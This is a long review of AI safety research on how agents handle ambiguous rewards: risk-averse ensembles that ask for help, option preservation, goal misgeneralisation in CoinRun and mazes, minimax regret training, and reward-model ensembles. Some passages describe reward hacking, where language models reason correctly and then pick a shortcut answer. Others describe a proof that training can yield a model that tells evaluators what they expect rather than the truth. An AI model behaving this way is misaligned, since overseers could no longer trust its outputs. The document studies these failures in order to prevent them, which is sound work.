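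The agent represents its doubt with an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks. Each network starts from different random weights, sees the training images in a different order and learns to predict the reward of every action. The networks agree closely about digits but can disagree about boots. The agent then builds its policy with a rule called k-of-N:

1. It draws N networks from the ensemble.
2. It finds the k networks under which its current policy does worst, and averages their predictions.
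3. It shifts its policy towards actions that do better under that average.
4. It repeats this with new networks, for 100 rounds in all.

For large N, this approximates the conditional value at risk, which is the mean of the worst k/N of cases. With 1-of-20 the agent is very risk-averse, and with 10-of-10 it takes the ordinary average.

Suppose twelve of twenty networks predict a reward of 0.5 for calling a boot an 8, the rest predict 0, and no other digit looks promising. The mean for "8" is 0.3, so an agent that averages the predictions picks 8. A 1-of-20 agent uses the worst prediction, which is 0, so it prefers the eleventh action, with its certain reward of 0.25. This agent is cautious because the networks agree about the eleventh action and disagree about the others.

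The researchers applied the rule in two ways. In one, the agent made a policy for a whole set of images together, and the worst networks were those that did worst on average across the set. In the other, it treated each image alone, and could pick out the networks that were worst for that image. This table gives the share of images for which the agent asked for help:

| Images | A typical single network | 1-of-20, images together | 1-of-20, each image alone |
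|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |

Treating each image separately has a large effect, similar to the advantage of planning step by step in Lavaland. A network's estimates may be pessimistic for one boot and optimistic for the next, so the pessimism partly cancels out over a large set.

On familiar digits, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help 0.03 per cent of the time when it treated the images together and 2.83 per cent when it treated each alone. The second figure comes from the paper's table, although the text puts it below 2 per cent. The agent asked far more often about unfamiliar images, and it still named about 97 per cent of digits correctly.

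### The same doubt without risk aversion

The 10-of-10 agent draws on the same ensemble as the 1-of-20 agent, so comparing them tests whether doubt is enough to make an agent cautious. When the letters were treated together, the share of requests for help rose from 3 per cent to 6 per cent as the agents became more risk-averse, so the averaging agent's share was about 3 per cent.

An agent that averages the ensemble should ask for help with letters about as often whether it treats the images alone or as a set. It chooses the action with the highest mean prediction for each image, and the other images in the set don't affect that mean. On digits, the 10-of-10 agent asked for help 0.02 per cent of the time both ways. So for letters treated alone, a typical single network asks for help about 1 per cent of the time, an averaging agent about 3 per cent, and a 1-of-20 agent 68 per cent.

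Doubt alone therefore has a small effect. In the example of the boot, if only eight of the twenty networks had predicted 0.5, the mean for "8" would have been 0.2 and the averaging agent would have asked for help too. It asks whenever disagreement pulls the mean for every digit below 0.25. But an agent certain of those same low means would also ask, just as a robot certain of a garden penalty of 3 keeps to the path.

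How often the agent asks also depends on the reward for asking. When the researchers raised it from 0.25 to 0.5, the cautious agents asked for help with nearly all the unfamiliar images. They also asked more about digits, up to 7.63 per cent of the time for the 1-of-20 agent with images treated alone. At a reward of 0.1, they asked less often about unfamiliar images and almost never about digits.

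### Caution without an obvious safe option

An agent could pass the first test by learning that one particular action is always safe. The second task removes that action. Naming digit a earns a reward of a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong. Answering 0 therefore yields 1 or about −0.22, and answering 9 yields 10 or about −1.22. When all ten digits are equally likely, every answer has the same expected reward, −0.1, but lower digits carry less risk. When shown clothing instead of digits, the risk-averse agents named lower digits on average than the agents that ignored risk. The difference was smaller for letters.

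The third task again lets the agent ask for help, but the value of asking depends on a signal. Asking gives 0.05 when the signal is on and about −1.22, as bad as the worst wrong answer, when it is off. With unfamiliar images, the risk-averse agents asked much more often than the averaging agent when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and chose low digits instead.

Caution also worsened performance on familiar digits in this task. With help available and each digit treated alone, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 10.42 per cent of familiar digits and named 84.13 per cent correctly, while the averaging agent asked for help with 0.07 per cent and named 99.28 per cent correctly.

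In the last task the agent has to plan ahead. It drives a car along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side, at a speed from 0 to 3. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in the ditch and loses twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test.

The networks all give high reward to driving fast on an empty road, but their training data doesn't show the reward for hitting an obstacle there. Suppose a fraction q of them penalise hitting an obstacle on the road as they do in the ditch. The average reward for driving over an obstacle at speed v is then v − 2qv. If q is below one half, this rises with speed, so a driver that maximises the average and cannot change lanes does best at full speed. A driver that plans for the networks with the penalty will slow down.

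The more risk-averse policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. The policies without risk aversion almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the average reward function of the agent's belief, which reflects the clear evidence that driving faster brings more reward. The ensemble included the possibility that hitting obstacles was bad, but averaging its reward functions hid this from the policies without risk aversion.

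### How far an ensemble can stand in for a posterior

The random starting weights, the network architecture and the training method implicitly determine an ensemble's prior, which may leave out possibilities that people would take seriously. If only one of the 2,000 networks penalised a certain kind of accident, that network would appear in just one of the 100 rounds of the 1-of-20 rule and have little effect on the policy.

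Networks trained in the same way can also agree on an answer that their training gave them no good reason to choose. When the 1-of-20 agent did not ask for help with a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as O, S, I or Z. The agent had never learned that it should treat an O as a zero, but its networks agreed that it should, so no disagreement triggered a request for help. A delivery robot whose networks all classified a garden as a wide path would drive across it under any of these rules.

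The researchers also varied the amount of training data, with some noise added to the rewards. With only 1 per cent of the digits, about 600 images, making the agent more risk-averse did not make it more cautious. The networks had not learned that the eleventh action gives a small but steady reward, so they were as uncertain about it as about the others. An agent needs to be sure of a safe option before its doubt about the rest can lead it to choose that option.

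The link between risk aversion and caution was stronger with 10 per cent of the data than with all of it. In a strict Bayesian analysis, if the prior treated rewards for digits and boots as independent, more digits would leave doubt about boots unchanged. In an ensemble, further training on digits can make the networks' predictions about boots converge too, which may explain why the link was weaker with the full data. But three amounts of data are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers also changed the batch size and the number of passes through the data, so the cause is unclear.

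These experiments can't establish how caution changes over a long deployment. The design stops the agent from learning once training ends, so its doubt persists. The unfamiliar environments have no defined reward, so the researchers judge the agent's caution only from what it does. The tasks are also small, yet training the ensemble for each image experiment took about 50 hours on a graphics processor. The driving agent knew exactly how its actions would move the car, and its planner had to evaluate each policy exactly, which is impractical in most real environments.

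### Keeping options open until a correction arrives

Instead of avoiding uncertain outcomes, an agent can avoid closing off outcomes that it may later want. The formula of Turner and colleagues for an agent awaiting the true reward function implies that it should give some weight to how well it could still pursue other goals. They tested an existing method of this kind, called attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent the reward

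task reward − λ × average change in how well it could pursue each of 20 other goals.

The agent measures each change, up or down, against what would have happened if it had done nothing. The 20 goals are random, so they stand for a range of things people might want, but the agent does not infer them from anyone's behaviour.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In one, taking the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good. In the other, a person paces across the robot's path. An ordinary agent and an option-preserving one each acted for ten steps without knowing the true reward. Turner and colleagues then scored each agent as if it had learned the true reward after those ten steps and acted optimally from then on.

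| Difference in score, option-preserving minus ordinary | Crate | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards for which the difference was positive | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean difference over those 1,000 rewards | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reward that penalises the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

As Turner and colleagues say, the large gains are unsurprising, because the method was designed in earlier work to pass these tests. The small losses on the opposite reward are more informative, because they mean the agent would have done nearly as well if people had wanted the crate in the corner. For random rewards, the benefit was clear in the crate world, but the median difference in the other world was slightly below zero. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two worlds differ.

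The theory behind the test assumes that the person will eventually announce the entire reward function, which is more than ordinary behaviour could reveal. The agent's doubt is therefore sure to end, and the longer it expects to wait for the announcement, the weaker its reason to keep options open.

In attainable utility preservation, by contrast, the designer fixes λ. The agent would keep preserving options even if no announcement ever came, but its caution would come from λ rather than from doubt about what people want.

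### Assistants that work out a person's goal

In recent work on assistance games, the agent keeps learning while it acts. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* helps a person build a structure in a version of Minecraft without being told what the structure should be. The method extends AlphaZero, which learned to play board games by combining neural networks with search. It separates predicting what the person wants from choosing what to do. In a study with human participants, people needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone.

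That measures help rather than caution, and the task is poorly suited to finding caution that lasts. Each block the person places gives the assistant evidence about the structure, so its doubt should shrink as the building goes up. Its reason to hold back should shrink too, as it did for the robot that became less obedient as it saw more orders.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a much smaller building task, in which the person wants one of two shapes made of blocks. The robot keeps a probability for each shape and updates it after every move the person makes. How much it learns from a move depends on the person's whole policy. Suppose the first block can go on top or at the side, and either position fits both shapes. If the person chooses at random, the move leaves the robot's probabilities unchanged. If the person always starts at the side for one shape and on top for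 the other, and the robot knows this, it can tell from the first move which shape the person wants.

A person who teaches on purpose can therefore remove ambiguity that ordinary behaviour would leave. This makes the assistant more useful but also removes a reason for it to be careful. To test whether remaining ambiguity can keep an assistant cautious, researchers would need a task with two possible goals that call for the same actions during a long period of shared work and different actions once conditions change. They could change the conditions after ten hours for some assistants and after a thousand for others, then compare how often each group stopped to ask.

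## Experiments with trained networks that hold no explicit doubt

The agents in the experiments above kept a set of candidate reward functions because researchers had designed them to. Most trained agents have no such set. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its behaviour earns a high reward. This produces a single policy even if several goals would have earned the same reward in training, and the finished network contains no record of the alternatives.

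### How a network settles an ambiguity

Suppose an agent plays a video game in which it earns 1 for reaching a coin, and in training the coin always lies at the end of the level. A very simple network values each place using two features. The coin feature is 1 where there is a coin and 0 elsewhere. The end of the level is easier to see, so the end feature is 3 there and 0 elsewhere. The network multiplies these features by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Since the coin and the end always appear together, the weights fit the training data perfectly whenever

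w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Value of a coin alone | Value of the end alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1/3) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. That direction is always (1, 3) here because every training example has those features. If both weights start at zero, w₂ stays three times as large as w₁, and training stops with the weights at (0.1, 0.3), the smallest pair that fits. When someone moves the coin to the middle of the level, the agent runs past it to the end.

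The 0.9 reflects only how strongly the input represents the end of the level. It is not a degree of confidence, and nothing in the network marks it as a guess. A Bayesian learner that started with independent normal priors for the two weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1, would have the same average weights of (0.1, 0.3) after the same training. But it would still give a probability of about one in three to the coin being worth more than the end. The trained network has only the average, and an agent that could ask a question or used a risk-averse rule would also need the spread around it.

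The result also depends on the starting weights. Suppose earlier training, with coins in the middle of levels, had already set the weights to (1, 0). The new levels would then produce no error, so the weights would not change and the agent would go for the coin.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that much the same arithmetic describes real networks fairly well. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a given shape and colour, then trained many of them on a different object. They tested each of 298 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Their model gives each feature a strength and treats each stage of training as a move to the nearest weights that give the goal its required value. With strengths of 1 and 3, the model's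 formula produces exactly the weights in the coin example.

Training had not constrained which object the agents would choose in most of these pairs, but their preferences were quite consistent. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still placed some value on the first goal's features after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value the second goal's other feature less.

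The model has 57 parameters. After being fitted to agents trained in one stage, it could predict the preferences of agents trained in two. An outside observer may therefore be able to forecast which goal training will favour, even though the agent has no record that training could have favoured another. These forecasts come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent.

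### The coin experiments

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but was placed at random in the test. The agent still moved through the test levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

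An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw score is an unreliable measure of whether it seeks them. In a later *CoinRun* experiment (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Greater skill at avoiding obstacles could explain that small gap. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see coins, so the coin may still have had a slight influence, like the 0.1 in the example.

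Goal generalisation improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

One training run can resolve the same ambiguity in two ways. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. Neither had learned to value the coin; the actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value the wall.

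In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It therefore generalised by colour, whereas Brown and Young's agents usually generalised by shape. The training reward did not favour either feature, and the outcome depended on details of the network and its images.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar effect in language models. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right. When trained on shuffled options, it chose A about a third of the time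 and got about 67 per cent right. Some larger models relied less on the shortcut and kept most of their accuracy.

Some models wrote out reasoning that reached the right answer and then chose A anyway. For the slightly larger Qwen2.5 3B, an automated judge found this mismatch in 66 per cent of test questions, while a check that only compared numbers found it in 19 per cent. In these cases, the model's output contained the information needed for the intended task, but that information did not control its choice. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled options only partly repaired some models. Two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on a small set of questions from other subjects.

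### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

The 2 per cent result suggests looking for training situations in which the goals call for different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse when ordinary training makes too little use of such situations, and test a method that seeks them out. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, which is an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. In their main example, a mouse in a maze should go to the cheese, and the proxy goal is to go to the corner where the cheese usually is.

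A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best attainable value under the true goal. They study a distribution shift that raises the share of distinguishing levels from α in training to a larger β in deployment. They worry most about the case where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

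Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so Theorem 1 assumes that it stops at some policy whose average value is within ε of the best possible. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the theorem states that if α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C there. Suppose 1 per cent of training levels have the cheese away from the corner (α = 0.01). A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best (ε = 0.02) could produce it. If every deployment level is distinguishing (β = 1) and C = 0.5, the same mouse loses more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, because it leaves out the inductive bias of the learning method.

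Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret instead, where

regret in a level = best attainable value − value of the agent's policy.

An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to keep its regret low even on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best value in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because a policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture.

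This worst case differs from the one in risk-averse rules. The adversary varies the level while the reward function stays fixed, whereas the cautious delivery robot considers one garden under several reward functions.

The experiments used three kinds of maze, each a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in that mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and did separate runs with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

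| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the last maze, training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good plan. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, which made most of the keys useless.

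The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains the agent on them again. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the true goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it generalised well in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero that they tested.

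The exact best score is usually unknown outside an experiment, so the practical versions used the highest score the agent had reached so far in that level. In the keys-and-chests maze this estimate was often too low, because an agent seldom reaches a high score by chance when there are few chests. The adversary then misidentified which levels had high regret, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The storing method also fails when no distinguishing level appears. ACCEL could still succeed in that case, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

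Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the method assumes that designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward in those levels is reliable. An adversary could easily put a garden in the delivery robot's simulated route, but someone would still have to set the penalty for crossing it at 10 or zero, and the record of path deliveries doesn't show which is right. If a reward model learned from the same record supplied the penalty, the robot would train on the model's guess as though it were certain. When someone already knows the right reward, minimax regret uses it to give the robot a better goal, but the robot still has no doubt about that goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as underspecified in the rare levels, which would reintroduce the doubt.

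### When no training level tells the goals apart

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the goals have the same optimal policies under every condition available for training. They prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. The proof assumes that the training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally under the training conditions, and that under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for one goal performs very badly on the other.

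The proof is short because an agent with the wrong goal already passes every possible test in training. Skalse and colleagues showed in Theorem 4.2 that such goals arise easily when the dynamics change.

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to training an AI to answer questions honestly. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two policies agree on all the code the engineer judges correctly, so more of these labels would never favour one over the other. They differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the pattern is learnable, the model that predicts the engineer scores strictly better, and every agent that is optimal by that feedback will be dishonest.

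The result shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Real training methods favour some of the agents that pass over others. In the coin example, gradient descent from zero always gives (0.1, 0.3), although (1, 0) also fits. This inductive bias can protect the intended goal, but only if it happens to favour that goal, and the training score can't show whether it does.

### Asking an expert in unfamiliar situations

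Designers who can't remove an ambiguity in training could try to make the agent notice it later. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this with the CoinRun agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained it as usual, with the coin at the end of each level, and then let it ask for help in 1,000 levels where the coin was elsewhere. Whenever it asked, a second agent trained on randomly placed coins chose its next action. Asking did not reduce the reward, so the researchers compared methods that asked on the same share of steps.

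In the first tests, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities were unusually spread out, which might indicate that it was undecided. All five ways of measuring this spread worked better than never asking. But most of the requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, even though this was the only important difference from training, because the network had already settled on going right.

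The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a program that learns what familiar inputs look like and flags the rest. It did only slightly better than the earlier measures when it examined the screen image, in which the coin is tiny. It did better when it examined the network's internal features. Asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the best detector and significantly better than the measures of indecision. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests succeed because some come early, before the agent has made a mistake.

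To see what a good rule would look like, they trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One saw the screen, and it asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the original agent's internal features. It asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

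Trinh and colleagues infer that the original network does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The ledge rule earned a high score without using the coin, so the features might contain a faint trace of the coin that went unused. If they are right, no method that reads doubt from the network could find any doubt about coins.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agent could not practise with the expert during training. To choose settings without seeing the test, the researchers simulated the test on the training tasks, with the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the learner.

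No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments, and random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Choosing settings by their actual test results helped little in most environments. Replacing the simple rules with networks trained on the test itself greatly improved results in 10 of the 19, so the main weakness was the simplicity of the rules. Among rules for asking that were trained on the test environments, those given the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire helpful information about its uncertainty that others can easily extract.

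### Training several solutions that disagree

Another approach is to prevent training from narrowing the possibilities to one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own predictions. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both get every training picture right. The label of a single cow in the desert would show which one is correct.

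An ordinary ensemble may fail to contain both. Lee and colleagues argue that its members all share a preference for simple solutions, so they could all learn the background. The same problem appeared in the k-of-N experiments, where 2,000 networks agreed that a letter O was a zero. Lee and colleagues counteract it by training each head on two requirements:

1. It must predict the labels of the training pictures correctly.
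2. On unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, its predictions must be as close as possible to statistically independent of the other heads' predictions.

The method trains the heads to be independent, not merely to disagree, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer on every new picture while still relying only on the background. After training, the method finds the new pictures on which the heads disagree most. Someone labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head that does best.

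In tests where the label and the misleading feature matched in every training example, four labels from the new conditions gave better results than two methods of further training that used 128 labels. This is strong evidence that a few well-chosen questions can resolve an ambiguity that a large training set leaves open. In the coin game, one head of the network could learn to assign value to the coin and another to the end of the level, and a single labelled level with the coin in the middle would show which head is correct.

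The method needs pictures from the new conditions before the agent has to act in them, and someone who can label them. A designer who has never thought of gardens will not collect unlabelled pictures of gardens. The heads represent doubt only temporarily, because the method ends by choosing one head and discarding the rest. The experiments involve classifying pictures and text, where a wrong answer does no damage, and they don't test whether an agent would wait for the label.

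### Guiding generalisation by intent

When people generalise from a demonstration, they usually consider what the demonstrator was trying to do as well as how things look. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer this intent for a robot arm. The model compares a person's demonstrations with examples of other behaviour in the same scenes and describes the difference in a phrase such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, the model identifies which of them serve the same role under that description. If the demonstrations showed a paintbrush, the robot can treat modelling clay as it would a paintbrush and ignore a toothbrush, without changing the reward function it learned earlier.

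Amin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with more than 50 new objects. They measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two robot movements the person would prefer. The method beat the next best one by 7 per cent in the two simpler tasks and 20 per cent in the two harder ones. A language model that mapped the new objects without first generating a statement of intent did worse, so the statement seems to help.

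This adds information about what people usually mean, which the demonstrations lack. It will often be better than a bias towards large or bright features. But the method still resolves the ambiguity without reporting it. A paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first covers the clay. Amin and colleagues note that the method may choose the wrong level of generality, and that it neither calibrates its confidence nor abstains when unsure. They also ran the matching step ten times for each new object and kept only the most common result, which discards differences between runs that might have been a crude sign of doubt. They propose asking the person further questions as future work.

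### Doubt that survives training but does not help

A network can instead keep a full posterior over its weights and make each prediction by averaging over many sets of weights drawn from it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied such networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The posterior preserves uncertainty about whatever the training data leave open, but the networks performed surprisingly badly when conditions changed.

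On ordinary photographs, a Bayesian network was more than 5 per cent more accurate than a single network with the most probable weights. On heavily pixelated versions, the Bayesian network got 44 per cent right and the single network 69 per cent. Bayesian networks also did worse on many other kinds of corruption. In another test, convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were trained on handwritten digits and then tested on photographs of house numbers. The Bayesian ones scored nearly 20 per cent lower than the single ones.

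The explanation is the same as for the garden. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, and the network receives them as zeros, so the weights that multiply them don't affect its predictions on the training data. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior, however many digits the network is trained on. Training that looks for the single most probable set of weights gives this weight its most probable value under the prior, which is normally zero.

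Now suppose noise lights up a corner pixel. The single network gives that pixel a weight of zero, while each network in the Bayesian average gives it a random weight. The random effects do not cancel, because the networks are not linear. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the pixel reads 1, and the next unit passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. The unit then outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5, whereas with a weight of zero it would output 0. The average therefore responds to a pixel that has no bearing on the digit. The same problem arises whenever some weighted combination of the inputs is constant throughout training.

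Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with very little spread in the directions that the training data leave open. The network then treats features that never varied in training as almost certainly irrelevant, which is sensible for corner pixels but could be disastrous for the delivery robot. If the robot's network had an input for gardens that read zero on every recorded route, this prior would set the garden weight close to zero. That amounts to choosing reward function A, so the robot would cross. A wide prior would have kept reward function B plausible. Both priors fit the recorded routes equally well, so to choose between them the designer has to know in advance which unfamiliar features people care about.

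Retained doubt can also make an agent cautious only if the agent can act on it. Izmailov and colleagues scored their networks on accuracy and required an answer for every image, so each network used its doubt only in the averaging that hurt accuracy. A network that could decline to answer might have asked a person when its sampled weights disagreed. With the same prior, though, it would be as likely to ask about a noisy corner pixel as about a flower bed. People who receive many pointless questions may stop answering carefully, and the robot has no reason to wait for a random answer.

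## Evidence from reward models for language models

Developers often tune chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An ordinary reward model returns one number for each answer and no measure of uncertainty. Researchers have also trained several reward models on the same comparisons, which shows how ambiguous the reward remains and whether an assistant can use that uncertainty.

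### A constant that never matters

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If two answers score 1 and 0, the formula predicts that people will choose the first 73 per cent of the time.

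Now add a number C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The difference becomes

(r(x, y₁) + C(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + C(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so scores of 6 and 5 predict the same 73 per cent. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, and more comparisons would never reveal it. This is a form of potential shaping, with the potential attached to the prompt.

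The constant doesn't affect the assistant either. Training usually maximises the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the assistant has moved. The best policy for this objective, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to derive their results, is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ λ) ÷ Z(x).

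Here π₀ is the original model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(C(x) ÷ λ), so this factor cancels. An assistant that knew about this ambiguity would have no reason to ask about it.

The constant would matter if a developer compared scores with a fixed threshold, for example by passing a prompt to a human whenever the best score fell below zero. It also matters when developers combine several reward models with a worst-case rule because, as in the garden, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which option the rule picks. It does not change which option has the highest average score.

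Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, uses the same penalty because arbitrary constants in the scores can look like large disagreements. The penalty provides the common zero that risk-averse rules need, but that zero is a convention that cannot be checked against the comparisons.

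### Disagreement about new answers

Other ambiguities affect which answer is best. Raters may have compared only short answers, or good answers may usually have been long. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models differ in such cases. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. They did this at three model sizes, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

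The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, were right on an average of 71.4 per cent of held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The researchers then had pairs of these models choose the best of several new summaries. The table shows how often both models chose the same one.

| Number of summaries | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | By chance |
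|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Some of the fall from top to bottom is expected, because a longer list contains more near-ties. The gap between the pretraining columns is more informative. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times understates how many rewards fit the comparisons, because much of how the reward model generalises to new answers comes from pretraining.

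The models also scored the same summaries differently. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winners an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when a small λ let the assistant move further from the original model. The training itself causes this distribution shift by pushing the assistant towards answers with unusually high scores.

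Some of this disagreement may not be residual ambiguity in the strict sense. The models learned from a limited number of noisy comparisons, and more comparisons of ordinary answers might have resolved part of it.

### Penalising disagreement

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about the reward could prevent it. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward, used it to label comparisons, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

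In one test, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Using the minimum or a variance penalty to combine scores did not lead to over-optimisation, but using the mean did when some labels were wrong. All three methods achieved higher true reward than a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent when some were flipped.

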